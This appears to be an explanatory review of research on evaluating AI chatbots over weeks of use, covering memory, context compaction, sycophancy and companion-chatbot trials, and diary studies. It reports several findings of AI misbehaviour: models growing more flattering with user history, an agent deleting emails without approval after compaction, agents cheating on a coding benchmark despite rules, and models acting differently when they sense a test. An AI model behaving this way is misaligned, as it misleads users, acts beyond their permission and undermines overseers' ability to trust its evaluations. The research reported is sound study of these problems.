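# Evaluating AI behavior over weeks of simulated or real use

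## What can change over weeks of use, and why a single test misses it

Longitudinal evaluation of AI means measuring the same AI system, the same user, or the same pair of them repeatedly over time. It is still uncommon, and most benchmarks score a language model's reply to a single prompt. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), this format hides behavior that builds up over extended interaction. People use the same assistant for months, for work, advice or company. Methods for studying such use include experiments with volunteers, analysis of chat logs, and simulations in which a second language model plays the user, though each captures only part of the real situation.

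*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. If all ten mentions fall in one conversation, the person may simply be curious about the subject, but one mention a week for ten weeks may indicate a more serious and lasting problem, even though the amount of text is about the same.

The case is invented, and ten mentions in an hour might also come from someone in acute crisis. But it shows that a count of messages leaves out how they are spread over time. A tester who opens any one of the ten weekly conversations finds a single remark about feeling low and, probably, a kind and sensible reply. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) makes the same point about psychosis, where each reply may look benign while the whole conversation shows a person deteriorating.

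Two units recur in this field. A turn is one message and its reply. A session is one uninterrupted conversation or work period.

### The system, the user and the surroundings

The text a chatbot works from can change over weeks of use, even though its underlying model usually stays fixed between updates. Many products now have a memory. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes the usual design, in which one component extracts short snippets from a conversation, another retrieves the relevant ones later, and a third inserts them into the text the model reads before it answers. The same question can therefore get a different answer in week six than in week one.

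*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured how a user's history affects sycophancy, which means affirming what a user says or wants whether or not it is warranted. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a study chatbot, sending 90 queries each on average. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without this history. A short profile of the user, of the kind that memory features store, raised overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even when the added conversations were synthetic and unrelated to the user, so some of the effect may come from the presence of any earlier text. The sample is small and newer models have replaced these, but a test without history would have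 missed these changes. In a higher-stakes case, *DelusionEval* (Moore, 2026) found that when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after 350 earlier messages were added.

Accumulated text can also approach the limit of what a model can read at once. Near that limit, the software around the model summarizes or cuts earlier text, which is known as context compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an example with an agent, a model that acts through tools such as an email account. A user asks the agent which emails to delete and tells it not to act until told to. The agent complies at first, but when the user prompts it to continue after compaction, it deletes ten emails without approval.

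In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints. The next compaction summary dropped 19% of them. It dropped 6% of requirements about what to build, but about 36% of instructions about how to work or what to leave alone. On a separate programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, about one rule on average was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The cheating began before any compaction, so lost rules cannot explain how it started. For the two models with large context windows that compacted regularly, the point at which compaction began had no measurable effect on task scores, so the scores alone would not have revealed the losses.

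Finally, the provider can replace or retune the model, for all users at once and on a date that none of them chose.

Users change too, in their trust, reliance, beliefs and habits. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalized chatbots, participants rated the chatbot as more competent and useful from session to session and felt closer to it, whichever version they used. A one-session test would miss this rise, and so would comparing the versions at the end, because these measures rose together in every group. Conversely, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that users may rate a tool highly at first because it is new, so a first session can overstate later ratings.

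The surroundings include events outside the conversation, such as an exam period, a lost job, a new relationship or the news. Mitchell and colleagues stress that a person's goals also shift over months, while most methods for training and testing models assume fixed preferences.

Drift is a lasting change in behavior, unlike random variation between days or runs. It is hard to establish because the two can look the same in a single comparison. Language models can answer the same prompt differently on two tries, and people have good and bad days, so one measurement before and one after cannot separate drift from noise.

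### Turns, task length and calendar time

A "long" evaluation can mean many turns, a long task, or a long stretch of calendar time, and reports on AI progress often make these easy to confuse. The best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is expected to complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

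A ten-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about ten hours. It does not mean that the AI worked for ten hours or that anyone watched it for weeks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) adds that its tasks involve no multi-turn interaction with a human. It is therefore unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean that the AI could replace a person who gets normal feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone.

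Calendar time can also pass with very little text. Someone who writes three messages a week for a year produces fewer turns than some programmers do in a few days. Mitchell and colleagues use narrative theory's distinction between the length of a story's text and the time that passes within the story. They worry that models judge elapsed time by the amount of text. The research they review found that models often fail to register the passage of time even when exact dates are available. A simulation that compresses ten weeks into an afternoon has to write the dates into the text, so it measures how the model responds to those dates.

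### A model of the loop

*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite? (2025)* describes use of a chatbot as a repeated game, in which the user's next state depends on the present state, the machine's reply and the environment. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, use a similar rule and add elapsed time and the way the system delivers its help. Both treat the AI's own state as given. With one more rule, for how the exchange changes the system, the loop closes:

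- xₜ = a(uₜ, eₜ): the user's input depends on the user's state and on outside events.
- yₜ = f(sₜ, xₜ): the reply depends on the system's state and the input.
- uₜ₊₁ = g(uₜ, yₜ, eₜ): the user's next state depends on the present one, the reply and outside events.
- sₜ₊₁ = h(sₜ, xₜ, yₜ): the system's next state depends on the present one and the exchange.

Here t is the number of the exchange, s is the model with its memory and accumulated context, u is the user's trust, beliefs, skills and habits, and e is outside events, including the time before the next exchange. Every line has a random component. A provider's update changes s independently of the exchanges.

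Suppose a user tells the AI that they suspect their colleagues are plotting, and the AI agrees. The user returns more convinced (g), and the AI's memory has stored the suspicion as a fact (h). Both influence the next reply, which can change the user again, creating a feedback loop. A single test measures the AI's reply (f) once, usually with an empty history and an input the tester wrote. It doesn't measure how the user (g) or the memory (h) changes.

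Designs for studying longer use treat these links differently. A randomized trial assigns each participant a version of a system by chance. In a diary study, participants regularly write notes about their use. Usage records, also called deployment telemetry, are logs of real use that a provider keeps or users donate. Replay keeps a recorded conversation up to some point and has another model write the next reply. A simulated user is a language model or a set of rules that plays the person talking to the AI under test. It usually follows a persona, which is a written description of that person's traits, goals and circumstances. A scripted history is a set of past sessions written in advance, which the tested AI reads but cannot change. Long-running agent simulations put an AI to work in an artificial setting, such as a business, for simulated weeks or months.

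| Design | System state and input → reply (f) | Reply → user's next state and input (g, a) | Exchange → system's next state (h) | Outside events (e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Randomized: chance assigns the version | Left running | Left running, if the study chatbot keeps a history | Left running; similar across groups on average |
| Diary study | Left running | Left running; visible through self-report | Left running | Left running; visible if participants note them |
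| Usage records | Left running | Left running; visible only in what users type | Left running, updates included | Left running; mostly invisible |
| Replay | Replaced: a new model answers | Cut: the recorded user was answering the old model | Cut: the old model's replies stay in the history | Fixed in the recording |
| Simulated user | Left running | Replaced by a model or rules | Left running, if memory persists between sessions | Replaced by a script, or cut |
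| Scripted history | Left running for the test questions | Cut | Replaced by the script | Replaced by the script |
| Long-running agent simulation | Left running | Replaced by simulated customers and others, or cut | Left running, compaction included | Replaced by the simulated setting |

The entries describe the usual form of each design, and individual studies depart from it. The row on replay is based on a limitation that *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark built from real chats, reports for its own multi-turn test. The test measures how a model answers a real conversation state, but not how the model's own earlier replies would have changed the conversation. The validity of tests with simulated users depends on whether the stand-in for g behaves like a person, which is a separate research question.

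### Conduct, outcomes and mutual response

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that researchers distinguish the system's behavior, the pattern of interaction, and the outcome for the user. A chatbot might repeatedly endorse a user's views (behavior), the user might ask it for advice more often (interaction), or the user might report less satisfaction with human relationships (outcome), and any of these can happen without the others.

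Researchers commonly measure an AI's conduct over thousands of turns with a grader, a language model that scores or labels the AI's behavior. Graders cost little to run, but their results can differ. In the study by Salle and colleagues, the share of constraints lost was 19% with one grader and 24.5% with a grader from a different model family. In staged tests, a model may also recognize that it could be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it would with real users.

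Measuring how AI use affects people requires a comparison. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues define the effect of a history of AI use as the state a person reaches after it, minus the state the same person would have reached after some alternative history. Nobody lives through both, so researchers compare group averages. Measuring people before and after they use AI is not enough, because people also practice, tire and forget without it. If the gap between the groups is smaller two months after the study than right after it, the AI group may have slipped back, or the other group may have caught up.

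What people produce with an AI is different from what they can do on their own. In a classroom experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyzed, AI tutoring substantially raised practice scores but produced no detectable gain on a later exam taken without the AI. They also caution that people who do worse after losing a useful tool may not have lost any skill.

Many studies compare groups using Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If one group averages 5.0 on a loneliness scale, the other averages 4.6, and the standard deviation is 0.8, then d is 0.5. An average can stay the same while half the participants become more dependent and half become less so. To detect this, researchers need to measure within-person change, which is how each individual varies over time, as distinct from differences between individuals.

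Changes in how the user and AI respond to each other are the hardest to measure. In *Tailored to you*, closeness to the chatbot and voluntary disclosure of personal information rose together, but this doesn't show whether either caused the other. The paper suggests testing whether a shift in perception at one session predicts a change in behavior at later ones. That requires measuring the same people many times, and even then an outside event could cause both changes.

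### The case for long-term measurement

Mitchell and colleagues want language-technology researchers to build metrics for changes in users' behavior, datasets that follow interactions over long periods, and training methods that account for long-term effects. They would treat the model as an intervention on people, like a drug or a teaching method, and borrow questionnaires on loneliness, dependence, workload and well-being from the behavioral sciences. They also explain why each effect they list takes time to appear. For instance, attachment strengthens as the AI remembers more, and skills fade through lack of practice, which a single session can't show.

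The proposal is a position paper with no new data. Its most ambitious step is to estimate users' psychological states from their messages and use the estimates as a reward in training. This looks premature because, according to the paper, poorly validated estimates of this kind are weak and specific to their context, and a user who doesn't mention a symptom may still have it. A model trained on this reward could learn to change how people write without improving their wellbeing.

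The same paper's comparison of methods is more immediately useful, though it covers only studies of effects on people and leaves out scripted histories and agents at work. Simulations can test harmful scenarios at scale without exposing anyone to them, but they grow unrealistic over long spans and can reproduce stereotypes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them for risks not yet visible in real data, but concede that they cannot reveal risks absent from the models' training data. These two claims are in tension, and simulations are probably better at extending known problems than at finding new ones. Field studies, which include diaries and usage records, capture natural behavior across many tasks and kinds of people, but they cannot establish cause and effect, and companies hold most of the data. Trials can isolate causes, but some participants drop out, and participants know that someone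 is logging their conversations. Trials also typically last weeks, while much of the use that worries researchers goes on for months.

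## Randomized trials in which people use an AI for weeks

Randomly assigning people to different versions of an AI makes the groups roughly similar in age, loneliness, earlier AI use and every other trait. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, and similar people have stayed in each, the assigned AI is the likely cause. Since 2024, several research teams have run such trials for one to four weeks, mostly with chatbots that offer advice or company. The average effects are small, and how to interpret them depends a good deal on what the comparison group did and who dropped out.

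### The steps of a trial

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. This trial, the fourth of five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, has a typical design.

Participants first completed a baseline survey, which asked among other things how well the people in their lives understood them. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o under different hidden instructions. A sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, a neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging version looked for flaws in the user's reasoning. Because models tend to agree with users anyway, the researchers ran the neutral replies through the model again to remove leftover praise. The fourth group had no chatbot and completed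 only the first and last surveys.

Participants in the chatbot groups held 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each, about one every other day. They chose from 16 topics in which the user has done or is considering something questionable, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. With these topics, the chatbot versions differ in situations where agreeing with the user could do harm. The topics probably also make the effects larger than in ordinary use, where many requests give the chatbot nothing to affirm. Participants rated the chatbot and their own mood after each conversation. They also answered further questions every week and repeated the baseline scales at the end.

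Finally, the researchers compared the groups as randomly assigned, including people who left before the end. This is called intention-to-treat analysis. The team had registered its hypotheses and main tests in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking results afterwards.

The sycophantic version left people more inclined to take personal problems to the AI than the neutral version did. The gap between how inclined they were to ask the AI and to ask friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 (d = 0.20). Three weeks of sycophancy did not change how much time they spent with other people (d = −0.03).

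An effect of d = 0.2 is hard to notice in any one person. In a random pair with one participant from each group, the one from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use such systems. That is right if the effects last, but the trial ended after three weeks, and the researchers leave open whether the effects would grow or level off.

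Some of the evidence is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the four primary outcomes: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself. Satisfaction with social interactions was an exploratory measure, though a registered one. The finding that human interaction feels "more effortful" comes from a separate experiment in which 592 people had a single conversation and then predicted how a talk with a friend, partner or relative would go.

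### Closeness without memory

Participants in the sycophantic and neutral groups felt slightly better understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on, and the rise was steeper in the sycophantic group. The AI's memory cannot explain the rise, because the researchers reset the chat history after every conversation. In the loop described earlier, only the user's state changed. Answering the same question in 12 sessions could explain some of the rise shared by both groups, but not why it was steeper in one.

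The five-day trial in *Tailored to you* suggests the same conclusion. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot that received summaries of earlier conversations, a profile from an intake survey, or no information about the user, and closeness rose in every group.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, which recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the model used relationship-building behaviors such as humor, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. They did this with a steering vector, a fixed pattern that they added to the model's internal activations to make it warmer or subtracted to make it colder. They tested five strengths,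 from −1 to +1.

A written instruction would have been simpler, but users can talk a model out of it. When simulated users asked the models to change their manner midway, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the strongly steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points. In a weeks-long trial, users who can undo their assignment would gradually erase the difference between groups.

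The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. This factorial design let each participant contribute to three comparisons at once.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as participants wanting the AI more while liking it less. But most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so part of it may be a response to the study ending.

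Using a warm model rather than a cold one for four weeks made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals make even an effect of 0.2 standard deviations implausible. But both groups used an AI, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether using one at all is good or bad for people.

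Participants clearly noticed the memory, but it had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the model, or on their wellbeing. It did make the AI seem slightly more like a friend. Perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week across the groups, whereas it rose in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. The two trials used different models and questions, and half of the UK participants debated policy rather than talking about their own lives. Neither trial can show which of these differences matters. In both trials, the chatbot's memory explained little of how people's feelings toward it changed.

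### What the comparison group does

Much early evidence on AI companions came from surveys of existing users, who may have differed from other people before they started. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) ran a week-long experiment. One group chatted for 15 minutes a day with a friendly companion built on GPT-4, and a control group only answered questions about their loneliness. On average, loneliness was about 6 points lower on a 100-point scale after a chat than before it.

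But loneliness also fell by about 1.4 points a day in the control group, where nobody talked to a chatbot. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. Without a control group, the chatbot would have appeared to cause the whole decline over the week.

Companion users' loneliness scores before each chat averaged 36.6 over the week, while the control group averaged 37.1 on day 2, 35.0 on day 3 and 33.1 on day 5. People felt less lonely right after talking to the companion, but these figures provide no evidence that they began the next day less lonely than people who had never used it.

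A control group can also reveal a benefit that a before-and-after comparison would hide. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) is a six-week trial of Flourish, an app with an AI wellbeing coach, among US college students. The researchers wanted to know whether the app raises wellbeing, protects against a decline, or both. If an approaching exam period makes everyone feel worse and the app halves the decline, its users will still feel worse than when they started.

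In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 participants use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). There was no group without an AI. They measured loneliness, socializing with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, which means compulsive use with harmful consequences.

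Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. The researchers caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Personal conversations left people very slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did (by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4) but very slightly less dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 5). The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so the comparison misses any attachment that formed in the first few days.

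Giving the control group a comparison activity can keep the demands on both groups similar. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to use either Replika, a companion chatbot, or word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Both tasks involve typing alone on a device, and both groups had the same surveys, reminders and interviews. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire for company and support on days 7 and 14 (1.95 against 1.46 on day 7, on a five-point scale), but the difference was gone by day 21.

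| Trial | People analyzed | Length | What chance decided | Group without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 12 sessions in three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or none | Yes, surveys only |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,996 | Weekdays for four weeks | Warmth, topic and memory | No |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Daily for 28 days | Text or voice, and topic | No |
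| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 | Daily for 21 days | Replika or word games | Yes, word games |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 | Daily for seven days | Companion or none | Yes, daily survey |
| *Tailored to you* | 992 | Daily for five days | Source of personal information | No |

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial has two groups of n people each, and the true difference between them is d standard deviations. Because of chance, the measured difference varies around d with a standard error of √(2/n). A result usually counts as significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of trials to pass that mark, which researchers call 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in all. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

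n ≈ 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d² people per group

A trial needs 16 / 0.04 = 400 people per group to detect an effect of d = 0.2, and four times as many to detect an effect half that size. If 20% of participants leave, the researchers must start with 400 / 0.8 = 500 per group, or 2,000 for a trial with four groups.

By this rule, Guingrich and Graziano's trial, which 78 people finished in one group and 77 in the other, could detect an effect of about d = 0.45. Its null results are evidence against a large effect of Replika on loneliness, but it could easily have missed an effect the size of those in the sycophancy trial. Kirk and colleagues had about 800 people with warm models and 800 with cold ones, enough to detect an effect of d = 0.14.

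Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 people per group, which by the same rule is enough to detect an effect of d = 0.22. Their main effects are close to that limit. Estimates that only just reach significance tend to be too high, because trials that underestimate the effect by chance miss the threshold. The true effects may therefore be somewhat below 0.2.

The rule covers one comparison on one outcome. To detect d = 0.30, *Tailored to you* planned for 380 people per group, about twice the number the rule gives, because the researchers wanted at least 90% power and allowed for testing many outcomes.

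### What repeated measurement adds

Measuring each person several times reduces the number of people a trial needs, up to a limit. If any two of a person's scores correlate at 0.6 and the effect is the same at every measurement, averaging k scores per person multiplies the required sample size by (1 + 0.6 × (k − 1)) / k. A trial that needs 400 people per group with one measurement would need 280 with four and about 253 with twelve. It would need at least 240 however many measurements it took, because averaging doesn't remove lasting differences between people.

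Adjusting for a baseline score can help more. If the baseline score correlates with the final score at 0.8, the adjustment cuts the required sample by 64%, from 400 to 144. This works for loneliness, which people can report before the trial, but not for closeness to a chatbot they haven't used yet.

Repeated measurement also shows how an effect changes over time. In *Tailored to you*, participants were initially less willing to follow advice from the two personalized versions than from the plain one (d = −0.35 and −0.41). Over the five sessions, the group whose chatbot used the intake survey largely caught up with the plain version's group. A one-session trial would have shown the drawback of personalization but not that it was fading by the end of the week.

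With enough measurements, researchers can also estimate how each person changes. Kirk and colleagues fitted a separate trend for each participant. Liking for the AI and sadness at parting both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 23% came to like the AI less but felt sadder at parting, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 assigned to a warm model instead of a cold one. However, the classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a very small fall in liking counts as much as a steep one.

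### People who leave

Randomization makes the groups comparable at the start, but attrition can undo this. De Freitas and colleagues limited their main analysis to people who completed all seven days. By then 23% of the chatbot group had left, compared with 14% of the control group, probably because participation took about 20 minutes a day in the chatbot group and less than two in the control group.

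Suppose, as an invented example, that the chatbot has no effect and both groups have an average loneliness of 36, but the people who drop out average 46. The remaining chatbot users then average 33.0 and the remaining controls 34.4, so the chatbot seems to lower loneliness by 1.4 points. The actual difference between the groups in the trial was about 5.5 points, too large for dropout of this kind to explain alone. The researchers also repeated the analysis with the dropouts included, and again with demographically matched participants, and got similar results.

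Analyzing participants by assigned group avoids selecting for people who stay, but it must still handle the missing answers from those who left. Ibrahim and colleagues used a method that draws on everything a participant reported before leaving. It assumes that these reports account for any link between dropping out and the missing scores. Someone who left because of a sudden crisis that no survey recorded would violate that assumption.

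Dropout in their trial was 15.7% in the chatbot groups and 10% in the group without one. They found no significant difference across conditions, but the published test statistic fits a comparison of only three groups, presumably the three chatbot groups. The comparison between sycophantic and neutral AI is therefore more reliable than any comparison with people who had no chatbot. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of those who had at least one conversation stayed until the final session, and dropout did not differ between groups.

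Retaining participants gets harder over longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey without random assignment, questioned 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, but only 439 (37%) answered a follow-up about a year later. The researchers adjusted for this with a model of who returns, but with almost two-thirds of the users missing, the results depend heavily on that model. Four-week trials lose far fewer people, partly because researchers pay participants for every week and the trials end before most participants tire of them.

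### Observation and many outcomes

The questions in a trial can change what participants notice. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in a separate one-session experiment that asked about loneliness only after the chat. Users of the companion were still less lonely than users of a chatbot that could only do arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar (d = 0.40), so the earlier questions had not caused the effect.

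Guingrich and Graziano waited until the last interview to ask whether they could collect the Replika conversations, so that participants would chat more naturally. They still checked daily screenshots and paid bonuses for regular use, and participants did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of those in the chatbot group who answered a follow-up said they had kept using Replika, compared with 62% for the word games. The trial therefore shows the effects of using a companion every day, which most of its participants would not have done unpaid.

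Behavioral measures reduce reliance on self-report. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would shut down and let them leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the AI. About 44% stayed. People with warm models reported more sadness at parting than people with cold ones, but they were not significantly more likely to say goodbye.

Testing many outcomes also raises the risk of false findings. If a trial tests 20 independent outcomes and the AI affects none of them, the chance of at least one result with p below 0.05 is 64%. Corrections set a stricter threshold for significance, to limit either the chance of any false finding or the expected share of false findings among those reported. Kirk and colleagues limited the expected share within groups of related outcomes, such as all the measures of attachment.

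Ibrahim and colleagues used the stricter kind of correction to account for comparing the sycophantic version with several other groups, but they applied it separately to each hypothesis. Their result on seeking advice from the AI has an adjusted p-value of 0.034, which would rise above 0.05 with a further correction for the four primary outcomes. The finding should be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

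### Heavy use inside a trial

Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about what was assigned. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants had to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day but could go on for as long as they liked, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. Those who used it more were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after adjustment for their starting scores. Because participants chose how much extra time to spend, heavy use may not have caused these differences. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more because of the breakup.

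Voluntary use also affects the trial's comparison of voice and text. Fang and colleagues report that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjustment for time spent with the chatbot. But the assigned version changed that time, with text users averaging 4.35 minutes a day and users of the engaging voice averaging 6.16. Someone who chats for six minutes a day is typical of the engaging-voice group but unusually keen for the text group. Adjusting for time therefore compares different kinds of people, which partly undoes the randomization.

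The same caution applies to explanations of why an effect occurs. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger impact on their relationships. But they did not randomize how humanlike Replika seemed, so another trait, such as a general readiness to report strong experiences, could explain both answers.

Researchers have to randomize the amount of use to learn its effect. Kirk and colleagues ran a second study in which 1,506 people talked to the AI once and returned a month later. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye to the AI after a month of use as after one session, but they had not been randomly assigned to the two studies. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave participants one 20-minute conversation and surveyed them later. Of those who had discussed a personal matter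 with GPT-4o, 75% reported following its advice, but their wellbeing did not improve. This kind of follow-up measures how long the effect of one conversation lasts, and dozens of conversations may have a different effect.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 625 regular users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased social interaction. This is better evidence that AI use affects loneliness than any correlation between loneliness and the time people choose to spend using AI. However, participants knew how long they were abstaining, and some may have expected to feel better for it. The researchers recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out many of those most attached to it.

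## Diary studies of everyday use

A trial can show that an average changed, but usually not what happened between measurements. Researchers use diary studies to find out why people use an AI, what they do with its answers and how they feel about it. Most of these studies have a few dozen participants or fewer and no comparison group, so they are more useful for discovering what happens than for showing how common it is or what causes it.

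### When participants write

In event-based sampling, participants write after each event of a certain kind. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) asked people who regularly used AI for emotional support to complete a form within a few hours of every such conversation. *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had ten people who used several AI models log each use for four days. Participants write while the details are fresh, but a day without an entry may mean either that they didn't use the AI or that they didn't bother to write.

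In time-based sampling, participants make entries at fixed times, whether or not anything notable happened. Yu, Wu and Lan (2026), in *When Nobody Around Is Real*, studied 20 newcomers to Social.AI, an app in which AI agents play all of the user's followers, and emailed them a link to that day's log every morning. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, collected 587 daily entries over four weeks from 25 patients who used AI for their health. One entry per patient per day would have made 700, so the researchers can tell that about 16% are missing.

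In experience sampling, a phone prompts participants at random times several times a day to report what they are doing and feeling at that moment. This method relies least on memory, but it often misses short activities. Someone who talks to an AI for 30 minutes of a 16-hour waking day is doing so at about 3% of random moments. Five prompts a day for two weeks would catch that person talking to the AI about twice, which may be why none of the studies in this section used the method.

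Researchers can also combine reporting schedules. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind participants used Be My AI, an app that answers questions about images, for ten days. They sent a short description of each interaction and answered further questions at the end of the day. From the fourth day on, they had to submit at least 25 interactions, so the number of entries doesn't show how often they would normally have used the app.

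For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about romantic relationships with an AI, some of which had lasted more than a year. Twelve then completed a retrospective diary instead of recording events on the day they happened. They had one week to look through their old chats and choose screenshots of key moments, such as the beginning of the relationship or a tense conversation. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a companion paper, adds that people still in a relationship could include chats from the study week. The screenshots preserve what both sides wrote at the time, but memory still affects which moments participants chose and how they explained them.

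### Reminders, pay, transcripts and interviews

Volunteers tire of writing, so researchers keep forms short, send reminders and pay for entries. Volpato and colleagues emailed participants a reminder every two to four days, required at least three entries in two weeks and paid £30 to £39 depending on how many they wrote. Of the 32 people who started, 24 finished. They wrote 92 entries, an average of 3.8 each. One participant described using AI at least six days a week, so the diaries probably missed many conversations.

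Pyo and colleagues received 12.9 entries per person in only four days, for about $35 per person. Their form used mostly short multiple-choice questions, while the form on emotional support asked for several written answers. The form may explain only part of the difference in the number of entries, because people probably also use AI more often for work and everyday questions than for emotional support.

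Uploaded transcripts let researchers compare what participants report with what the AI wrote. In the emotional-support study, 22 people shared 75 conversations. Participants often said they relied on the AI because it was always available, and in 12 participants' transcripts the AI repeatedly reminded them that it was there for them. In interviews, 21 participants described being in control of their conversations. Yet the AI's messages averaged 266 words, compared with 38 for users' messages, and in 42 conversations it asked a personal question within its first three messages. This suggests that the AI influenced the conversations more than participants noticed, though it doesn't prove they were wrong about being in control. Participants chose what to upload, so their most private chats may be missing.

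A closing interview lets researchers ask about unclear entries and about the time before the study. Volpato and colleagues describe trust developing from early skepticism to habitual use, but they base this mainly on interviews in which people recalled their earlier use. The diaries could hardly have tested this account, since they covered only two weeks and had about four entries each.

### What the studies found

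| Study | People | Length and timing | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volpato and colleagues | 24 | Two weeks, after each supportive chat | Trust grew as people learned to shape the AI's replies, alongside worries about flattery and dependence |
| Yu and colleagues | 20 | Seven days, daily | Early pleasure at the attention gave way to fatigue with repetitive replies |
| Pyo and colleagues | 10 | Four days, after each use | Everyone had a main model and used others for checking, refining or special tasks |
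| Chen and Hiniker | 16 interviewed, 12 with diaries | One week, looking back | AI partners gave comfort, but some people felt unable to quit |
| Cao and colleagues | 25 | Four weeks, daily | Patients used AI throughout their care, for emotional support as well as information |

The Social.AI study most clearly shows participants' reactions changing over the diary period. Yu and colleagues recruited only people new to the app so they could follow them from first use. At first, many participants enjoyed getting so many replies, and one felt like a celebrity. Another wrote on day 2 that the comments seemed to follow an emotional script, and by day 5 felt lonelier than without the app.

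The researchers coded 75 positive and 148 negative mentions over the week. Someone who made the same complaint every day could be counted seven times. The paper gives no daily totals, which would have shown how quickly the mood changed. Participants had also agreed to use the app every day. Someone who would normally have deleted it on day 2 had to continue, and this may have added to the fatigue.

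The four-day study is too short to show lasting change. Pyo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe how people respond to a major new model, a price change or a decline in quality.

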